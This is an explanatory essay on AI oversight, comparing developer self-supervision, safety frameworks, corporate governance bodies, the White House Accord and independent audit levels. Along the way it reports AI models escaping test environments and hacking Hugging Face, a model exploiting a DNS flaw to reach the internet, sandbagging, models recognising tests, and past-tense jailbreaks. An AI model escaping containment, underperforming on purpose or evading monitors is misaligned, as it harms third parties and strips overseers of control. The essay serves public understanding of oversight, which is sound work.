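# Who Should Oversee a Powerful AI System: The Developer Alone or Others Too

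## What overseeing an AI system consists of

Overseeing an AI system means watching what the system and its developer do, and being able to intervene when either goes wrong. The developer is the company that trains an AI model and controls access to it, such as OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, or Google for Gemini. These companies test their own models, write their own safety rules and decide when a model is ready for the public. Governments, independent researchers and courts also do some of this work, and people disagree about how much of it they should do.

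The argument over who should oversee AI is easily muddled because "oversight" covers four tasks. Seeing means getting information about the model, its training and its use. Judging means comparing that information with a standard of what is acceptable. Deciding means settling whether the company may train, use or release the model, and whether a release goes to everyone or to a selected group first, as with Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Enforcing means making the company follow the decision when it would rather not. A restaurant inspector may take part in all four. She reads the temperature of the fridge, compares it with the hygiene code, orders the kitchen closed, and fines the owner who reopens it anyway. With AI, the tasks are divided among different people, and the developer has a part in each.

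### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that make such models. It counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of ability tests, so an unchanged model can lose the label as better ones appear.

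A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without asking permission. Some developers publish their weights for download. The companies at the center of this dispute keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, so everyone else can only send requests and receive answers.

Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release. A model can cause harm even at that stage. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing, one of them unreleased, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

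Safeguards are measures meant to stop a system from causing harm. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor accounts for misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards, and it can be simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past them.

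Developers often publish a system card with a new model to report its test results. The card can give few details about how the company got those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The company under scrutiny writes both the system card and the risk report, a broader published document in which it makes its case about how dangerous its models are and how well it has contained the danger.

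### Why control of access matters so much

A researcher can test a released model by opening an account, but she needs an invitation to test an unreleased one. To find out what went into the training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on the company's own tests, she needs documents that the company holds, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. She can't build her own copy to study, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Developers can examine all of this because they own the servers, without needing a law to give them the task.

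There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Brundage and colleagues want far more scrutiny than exists today, but they accept that many safety details should stay confidential, partly because publishing a description of a safeguard can help someone break it.

Developers let outsiders assess their models under individual contracts, whose terms rarely become public. This gives the developer a lot of influence over when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is made public afterward. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test the Astra model before its public release. It got four, NPR reports, and also narrowed the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted for disclosing their working conditions, an assessment often needs 20 business days or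 more.

Deciding has a similar problem. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases.

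These are serious powers, but the Commission is badly placed to choose a model to recall while it is still asking how many incidents there were. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that Brussels receives incident reports without having the overall picture, and that it sometimes learns of incidents from the press. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists the follow-up questions that the Commission had just sent to the two companies, which were basic: how many incidents there were, what kind occurred in Europe, which models were involved, and what the companies had changed since.

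Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are doing. So although the developer has the best chance of seeing what happened, that chance isn't always good.

The same shortage of information affects court cases. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and asked a judge to order changes at the company. His complaint alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

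### What an evaluation is

Much of what people inside and outside the company know about a model's dangers comes from evaluations. In an evaluation, testers give the system a series of questions or staged situations and study what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model could break into a computer network. Others look for bad behavior, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Evaluators may also examine the company's safety procedures. Brundage and colleagues distinguish all of this from verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training.

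When TIME visited METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, in 2024, its researchers were trying to find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet and keep itself running. To give the model the best chance of succeeding, they provided the best prompts they could find, useful tools, and extra training in the skills it would need. If it still made no progress, they could be fairly confident that it would make none outside the tests, even if it were slightly more powerful.

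This argument is sensible as long as the model is far from succeeding and is actually trying. Both conditions are getting harder to count on. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, expected her team to become less sure of its assessments as models improved. In experiments, models have also scored below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they think nobody is watching.

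Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer through shortcuts without having the skill being tested. Test questions have also sometimes leaked into the training data, which makes the score too high.

Even an honest test score can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuning made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. In a separate medical study, models with strong test results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

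*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that part of the gap arises because tests sample particular tasks and conditions, and may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components that shape what a system does elsewhere. The paper also separates ability from tendency, since proof that a model can do something harmful is little evidence of when it would try. The problem grows when many agents work together, because each one adds variation to the result. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described the situation to NPR as "a mess."

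Evaluations are still useful. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research thinks there is now pretty strong evidence that current AIs are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

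A test is much better at showing a danger than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a practice network can clearly break into some networks, but one that fails might be incapable, poorly instructed by the tester, or holding back. METR's policy director told TIME in 2024 that "the evals are not ready," and in 2026 both the companies and the outside evaluators were still telling NPR that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. Developers' greater access gives them a better view of the system, but their own tests can't reliably rule out danger either.

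### Who holds which task

At the end of 2026 the tasks are divided roughly as follows.

| Task | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The developer; outside evaluators with its permission; the European Commission by legal right | The Commission put new questions about incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, as DN reports |
| Judging | The developer; outside evaluators; government institutes such as AISI and CAISI | SecureBio assessed Astra in four business days, as NPR reports |
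| Deciding | Mostly the developer; the Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU | OpenAI chose to test an unreleased model that then attacked Hugging Face, as CBS News recounts |
| Enforcing | The developer, for its own rules; the Commission, state attorneys general and courts, for the law | California asked a judge to order changes at OpenAI, as Associated Press reports |

The developer appears in every row of the table, but few people argue that it should oversee its system alone. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking all frontier companies to take in independent evaluators. The letter opens by welcoming similar calls from within the industry, citing posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. Later that month six companies signed a White House document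 promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator." But Brundage and colleagues say that audits complement a company's internal safety work and don't replace it.

The dispute is over who does each task, and whether they do it by right or only with the company's permission. A company can cut back a role that it grants voluntarily. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four research organizations in November fall short of that pledge, and also notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this.

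A legal right to information is more secure than access that depends on a company's invitation. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the AI Act, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Sources disagree on how far the Commission's legal right to see extends. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing, while NPR reports that the Act only recommends it. It is also disputed whether the Act covers the July attack. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore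 consider it inapplicable to such incidents. A Commission official believes it can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission's right has a gap at the stage when developers are working with models that no outsider has tried.

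## The case for leaving oversight with the developer

People who want to leave oversight with the developer start from the fact that it is already watching a model during training, before any outsider has tried it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the Trump administration's AI and cryptocurrency czar, thinks AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. He accepts the need for caution but thinks the warnings are "becoming a panic."

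### What the developer can do that others can't

OpenAI can look much deeper into its models than an outsider who only sends them requests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. Probes check the model's internal activity for patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the whole transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI uses this monitoring in its evaluations and in all its frontier reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

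This access also lets the company act quickly. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's settings for DNS (the internet's address book) and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

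OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face breach through the new monitoring. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. This is weaker evidence than the September incident, which nobody had planned, because the people who built the new monitoring already knew what had gone wrong in the breach.

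A developer can also respond quickly only to problems it has noticed. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to its models. They were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then, the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks.

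A third argument is that the weights are harder to steal if very few people can get near them. Anthropic protects its model environments with two-party controls and checks each user's access, and its outside evaluators send requests over a connection without ever holding the model. Every new overseer with deeper access is one more organization that a thief could break into or bribe. The contractors with the API key illustrate this risk fairly well, since they already had some access. But nobody got the weights in that incident, and an overseer can read documents and interview staff without having a copy of the model. The risk of theft therefore supports limiting overseers' access much more strongly than it supports having no overseers.

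Developers also have a financial reason to prevent harm, since a developer whose model causes damage can expect lawsuits, lost customers and nervous investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." The company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay was unlikely to leave it short of money.

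One objection to leaving oversight with the developer is that it would bear only part of the losses its system could cause. Anthropic, itself a developer, explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a corporation over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public can't. Economists call such costs externalities, and pollution from a factory is the usual example. Anthropic thinks AI may create externalities of unprecedented size, up to fundamental threats to humanity, and that the normal rules of corporate governance push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and some of the accidents that developers warn about would cost far more than that.

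The last argument is that officials could abuse oversight for political ends. An official who can forbid the release of a model can also influence who gets it, and may be tempted to keep the best version for the government or to punish a company that has annoyed the president. This worry is plausible in the United States, where Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman." If the administration licensed frontier models, it would be ruling on the products of a man the president's supporters see as an opponent. However, leaving the decision with Anthropic or OpenAI also gives a few people control of a powerful tool, and voters can't remove a chief executive.

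### How a safety framework works

Developers who supervise themselves do so under written rules called safety frameworks. The company picks a type of harm, such as hacking, and describes the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous in that way. It then tests its models against the description. When a model reaches that level, the company has to add safeguards before it goes further.

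OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of oversight by the developer. In August 2026, the company thought its Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, and announced this in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that label, which requires stronger safeguards.

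OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and delivered the verdict, though this looks less troubling because the company ruled against its own commercial interest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in the same weeks, and that it put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. A rewrite can make rules stricter, but the company was still changing them while its most dangerous model to date was approaching the top threshold.

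Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI (systems whose behavior departs from what people intend) in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research, including AI research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers a wider list of dangers, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic uses the second framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with other regulations, so the law already requires part of what looks like self-supervision.

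Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the report of August 14, 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." The public knows that senior people had argued for and against the change because Anthropic gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions and distortions. The Next Web reports that after 24 minutes the model produced a review that called the assessment largely faithful but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports." Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair. It published the report without addressing some of the points in more detail, which it said would have been worth doing with more time.

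This is unusually open for a company document, but it also shows how little the process involves outsiders, because the developer assesses its own models and uses one of them to review the assessment.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up bodies that are meant to be somewhat independent of the business. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. In January 2026 they appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026).

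The Trust gets its power from a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Its share of the board grew over time, and according to Anthropic, its appointees became a majority of the seven directors when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was appointed. The company must also give the trustees notice of certain actions that could significantly change the business.

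Anthropic's description of the Trust includes no direct power to stop a model. The trustees could replace directors who insisted on a reckless release, but Anthropic doesn't expect them to get involved in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They can also demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but hadn't done so by the time of The Next Web's article on the August report.

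A large enough supermajority of the other stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust's power grows. Anthropic defends this arrangement on the grounds that the Trust is an experiment and that people rarely get such a thing right on the first try. That's reasonable enough, but it means that investors, if enough of them agree, can change the body that exists to balance their influence.

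Anthropic's announcements about the Trust describe appointments, but no case in which the trustees removed a director or delayed a release. This may be because directors behave well, knowing the trustees could replace them, or because the trustees have never challenged them.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

On paper, OpenAI's structure provides stronger oversight. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds and sells the models. The foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors. The board also has a Safety and Security Committee, whose chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

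OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Below the committee, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

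Outsiders did much to secure these powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they used this to extract commitments. In the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company promises the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions. Senior company officials must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Neither side can terminate the agreement alone. But under the memorandum, the foundation only has to give advance notice before making a material change to the committee's authority.

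Campaigners who had opposed the restructuring were partly won over. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign, saw a problem with the foundation's power to fire directors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the two boards had the same members at the time, apart from Kolter, so the foundation's directors were unlikely to use that power against themselves.

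OpenAI had a year to find at least one more foundation director who would not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who also joined the safety committee and attends company board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, and he advises CAISI, the US government's testing body. His appointment gave OpenAI a skilled overseer, but at CAISI he now has to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, which is the work the government most needs from him.

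In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped anything. He declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A confidential committee would leave little public evidence whether it worked or not. But the public can't take much reassurance from a committee it can't see at work, even one doing an excellent job.

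### The White House Accord

The US government declared self-supervision its policy on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

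Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside
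- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with what they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government auditor and no single way of testing, so each company picks its own auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but for now a company that ignores the measures breaks no new rule. The text leaves open that the measures could become law later.

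He argues for it on the grounds that the companies understand the situation. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, adding that the executives know they have to do it, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. He also worries that, because American rules don't bind Chinese companies, a slowdown at home could give away the lead to China. But he has also called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax," so it is somewhat unclear what he wants the companies to police.

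The signatories didn't agree on what they had committed to. Amodei called the accord only "a start." Sacks, who wasn't a signatory, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. According to Basu, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, it weakens the argument from knowledge, because somebody at OpenAI knew enough to warn the people who could have acted, and they didn't act.

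### When companies stopped themselves

The best evidence for leaving oversight with developers is that they have paused their own work without being ordered to, even though pausing set them back. In August 2026 OpenAI demanded stronger proof that its models stayed aligned throughout training, and suspended the Astra work that didn't yet meet the new standard. Fraza's *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики* reports that much of the work was still on hold at the time. After the DNS incident in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

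Later in September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorized and for telling them what it had done. The trade-off was that a model that sticks strictly to its permissions may give up when a task gets difficult, and this one was less inclined to give up than earlier models.

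RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) treats the decision as proof that company judgment can work, since OpenAI chose not to ship a model that its safety team wouldn't clear. This is a fair point, because a company that cared only about sales would have found a way to call the model good enough.

Still, the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and customers could keep paying for it. Moreover, the bar Jain described was for shipping to users, and a company's staff can keep using a model it declines to sell. In August, for example, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It doesn't plan to release Model 2 and hasn't put it through its full set of pre-release tests.

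OpenAI's August pause came after the Hugging Face breach, and its September pause came after a model had already reached the internet. Both were good reactions to accidents, but the main argument for developer oversight is that the developer sees trouble coming. More examples of pauses made before an accident would strengthen that argument.

### The pledge that Anthropic removed

A voluntary pledge to pause development lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic removed it in February 2026. The company says on its website that it updated the policy to reflect its "current understanding of AI" and of how to reduce catastrophic risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic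 would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the less careful companies will soon have the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer. But the remaining promise applies mainly when it is easy to keep. It depends on a company having a significant lead, and nobody has one in a close race, when companies feel the most pressure to cut corners.

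OpenAI has run into the same problem. On November 30, 2026, it called on the leading developers to agree on shared limits that would require each to show it had sufficient safeguards before crossing the next threshold of ability. One purpose is to keep careful companies from losing out commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI says it would rather give up on superhuman AI than risk losing control of it. Its 11-day pause shows that a company can stop briefly on its own, but by asking for common rules, OpenAI more or less concedes that longer restraint is difficult to keep up alone.

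### Eleven months without filters

The most awkward episode for this view happened at Anthropic, a company with a strong reputation for caution. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers for its models, which are filters that stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers until April 2026.

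About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors who supplied the contractors vetted them, and Anthropic says many had no screening that could have stopped even the lower tier of attackers it plans for. An attacker could probably have gained access by applying for a job.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so none of this traffic reached reviewers. In its February risk report, Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk and had rated the danger from its models as "very low." It now says the rating should have been "low."

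To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people sent during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and most of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations touched on knowledge that could be used for good or harm.

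The gap probably caused no serious harm. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that it raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But that assessment relies on one of the company's own models sorting through 133 million exchanges, and on people reading 92 transcripts. Anthropic also writes that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

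Defenders of self-supervision can correctly say that the company closed the gap, published embarrassing numbers and corrected its earlier verdict. It deserves credit for that, but despite all its access and expertise, it overlooked a gap this large for eleven months.

### Changing the rules and keeping quiet

Anthropic's August report also shows how much depends on who writes the threshold. The company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, they might well have met the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but no outsider had to agree to it before it took effect.

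A public regulator can change its rules too, but it usually must announce and justify the change. OpenAI must notify two attorneys general of certain changes to its governance, and Anthropic needs approval from its trustees or a large majority of stockholders to alter its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither arrangement lets an outsider stop a company from rewording a threshold in its voluntary safety policy.

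Failures are even harder for outsiders to catch. The Hugging Face breach had a victim who could complain, and reporters sometimes get hold of internal warnings. Anthropic's employees can report broken safety commitments anonymously, but those reports go to the company. The missing filters had no obvious victim and didn't show up in any logs that anyone was reviewing. The public learned of the gap roughly four months after it closed, because Anthropic chose to write about it.

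Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The other companies may have had no such gap, never looked for one, or found one and not disclosed it, and outsiders cannot tell which.

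## The case for independent auditors

People who want independent audits don't think the public should have to trust a company's assessment of itself. They want outside experts to examine the company's confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. Shareholders rely on financial auditors similarly. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, and hackers they hire to test their security.

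An outside auditor should have no stake in a release. If she finds a problem a week before launch, she can report it without losing a bonus or ruining a year of her own work. Her independence in practice depends on who picks and pays her, but she has less reason to ignore a problem than the people who built the model do.

Advocates also expect private auditors to keep up with the technology better than a legislature can. Traditional standards take years to change, while AI abilities can change within months. If models learn to recognize a test, an auditing firm can write a new one without waiting for a vote, and a competing firm may write a better one.

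Miles Brundage, lead author on the January 2026 paper on frontier auditing, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The paper is openly advocacy, and some of its many co-authors work at organizations, such as METR, that could get more work if governments followed its advice. It is still useful for understanding what an audit would involve, because it describes the procedure in detail and plainly states what auditors can't yet do.

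### How an audit would run

The missing filters at Anthropic are a good test case. Suppose an auditor had arrived in autumn 2025, while the filters were still off on the contractors' platforms.

The auditor would begin by agreeing on the scope with the company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. This imaginary audit would probably have gone wrong because of its scope. If the contract had covered only the public version of Claude, the auditor might have found working filters there and looked no further. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn more.

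Next she needs a standard to judge the company against, which can be the law, good industry practice, or the company's own promises. In this case she would use the company's promise about its filters. Ideally she writes down her tests and pass marks before she sees any results, so that she can't adjust them to fit what she finds.

The auditor then gathers evidence. She could send dangerous requests through every route people use to reach the models, read the settings, ask for the logs and interview the staff who run each platform. At Anthropic, a request for the contractors' logs would have produced nothing, which is itself a clue. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

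The company may correct factual errors in the auditor's draft, and its objections go on the record. Her final report states the audit's scope, her conclusion and reasoning, how confident she is, and what the company should fix. The board receives the full report, while the public may get a summary that she has confirmed is fair.

An audit's findings can go out of date quickly, because an engineer can change a setting the day after the auditor leaves. A certificate should stop being valid when the facts behind it change. To keep up with such changes, Brundage and colleagues recommend a deep review of matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

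### Four levels of assurance

A favorable report means less when the auditor took the company's word for most things than when she checked for herself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much an auditor checked. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor works from | What she could still miss |
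|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Requests to the model, a few internal documents, and the company's word for the rest | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, safety documents, staff interviews, and repeats of some company tests | Problems in systems she didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
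| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and the authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion |

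An AAL-1 auditor would very likely have missed the gap at Anthropic, because she relies on what the company tells her and the company didn't know about it. An AAL-2 auditor would have caught it only if she had chosen to sample the contractors' platforms. An AAL-3 auditor would have had a good chance of catching it, because everything the company does is in scope.

The audit levels that would catch the most problems aren't ready. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

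So the available audits can find carelessness but rely on the company not actively lying. They would still be an improvement, since carelessness explains the missing filters and the DNS mistake at OpenAI. They would also improve on common practice, since SecureBio had only four business days with Astra, while even an AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks.

### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private firms to supervise AI companies goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that a government decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would then buy its regulation from one of these firms.

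The private regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits, would invent their own methods, such as hardware for monitoring, software for assessing risk or procedures for handling complaints. A developer that found its regulator slow or expensive could switch to another. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the government would require all of them to achieve the same outcomes.

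This last condition is the difficult part. If developers can switch regulators, a private regulator has a reason to be lenient, and only the government's checks discourage it. Those checks work well when failures are frequent and easy to count. A government could compare two firms that supervise delivery robots by counting how often the robots hit someone. But it can't wait for a few AI catastrophes to find out which regulator was too lenient, so it has to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

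Hadfield and Clark write in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the model won't work in all circumstances, although they think governments should act swiftly to make room for it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has an interest in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on their idea, notes that its proposal would cover the company.

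### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

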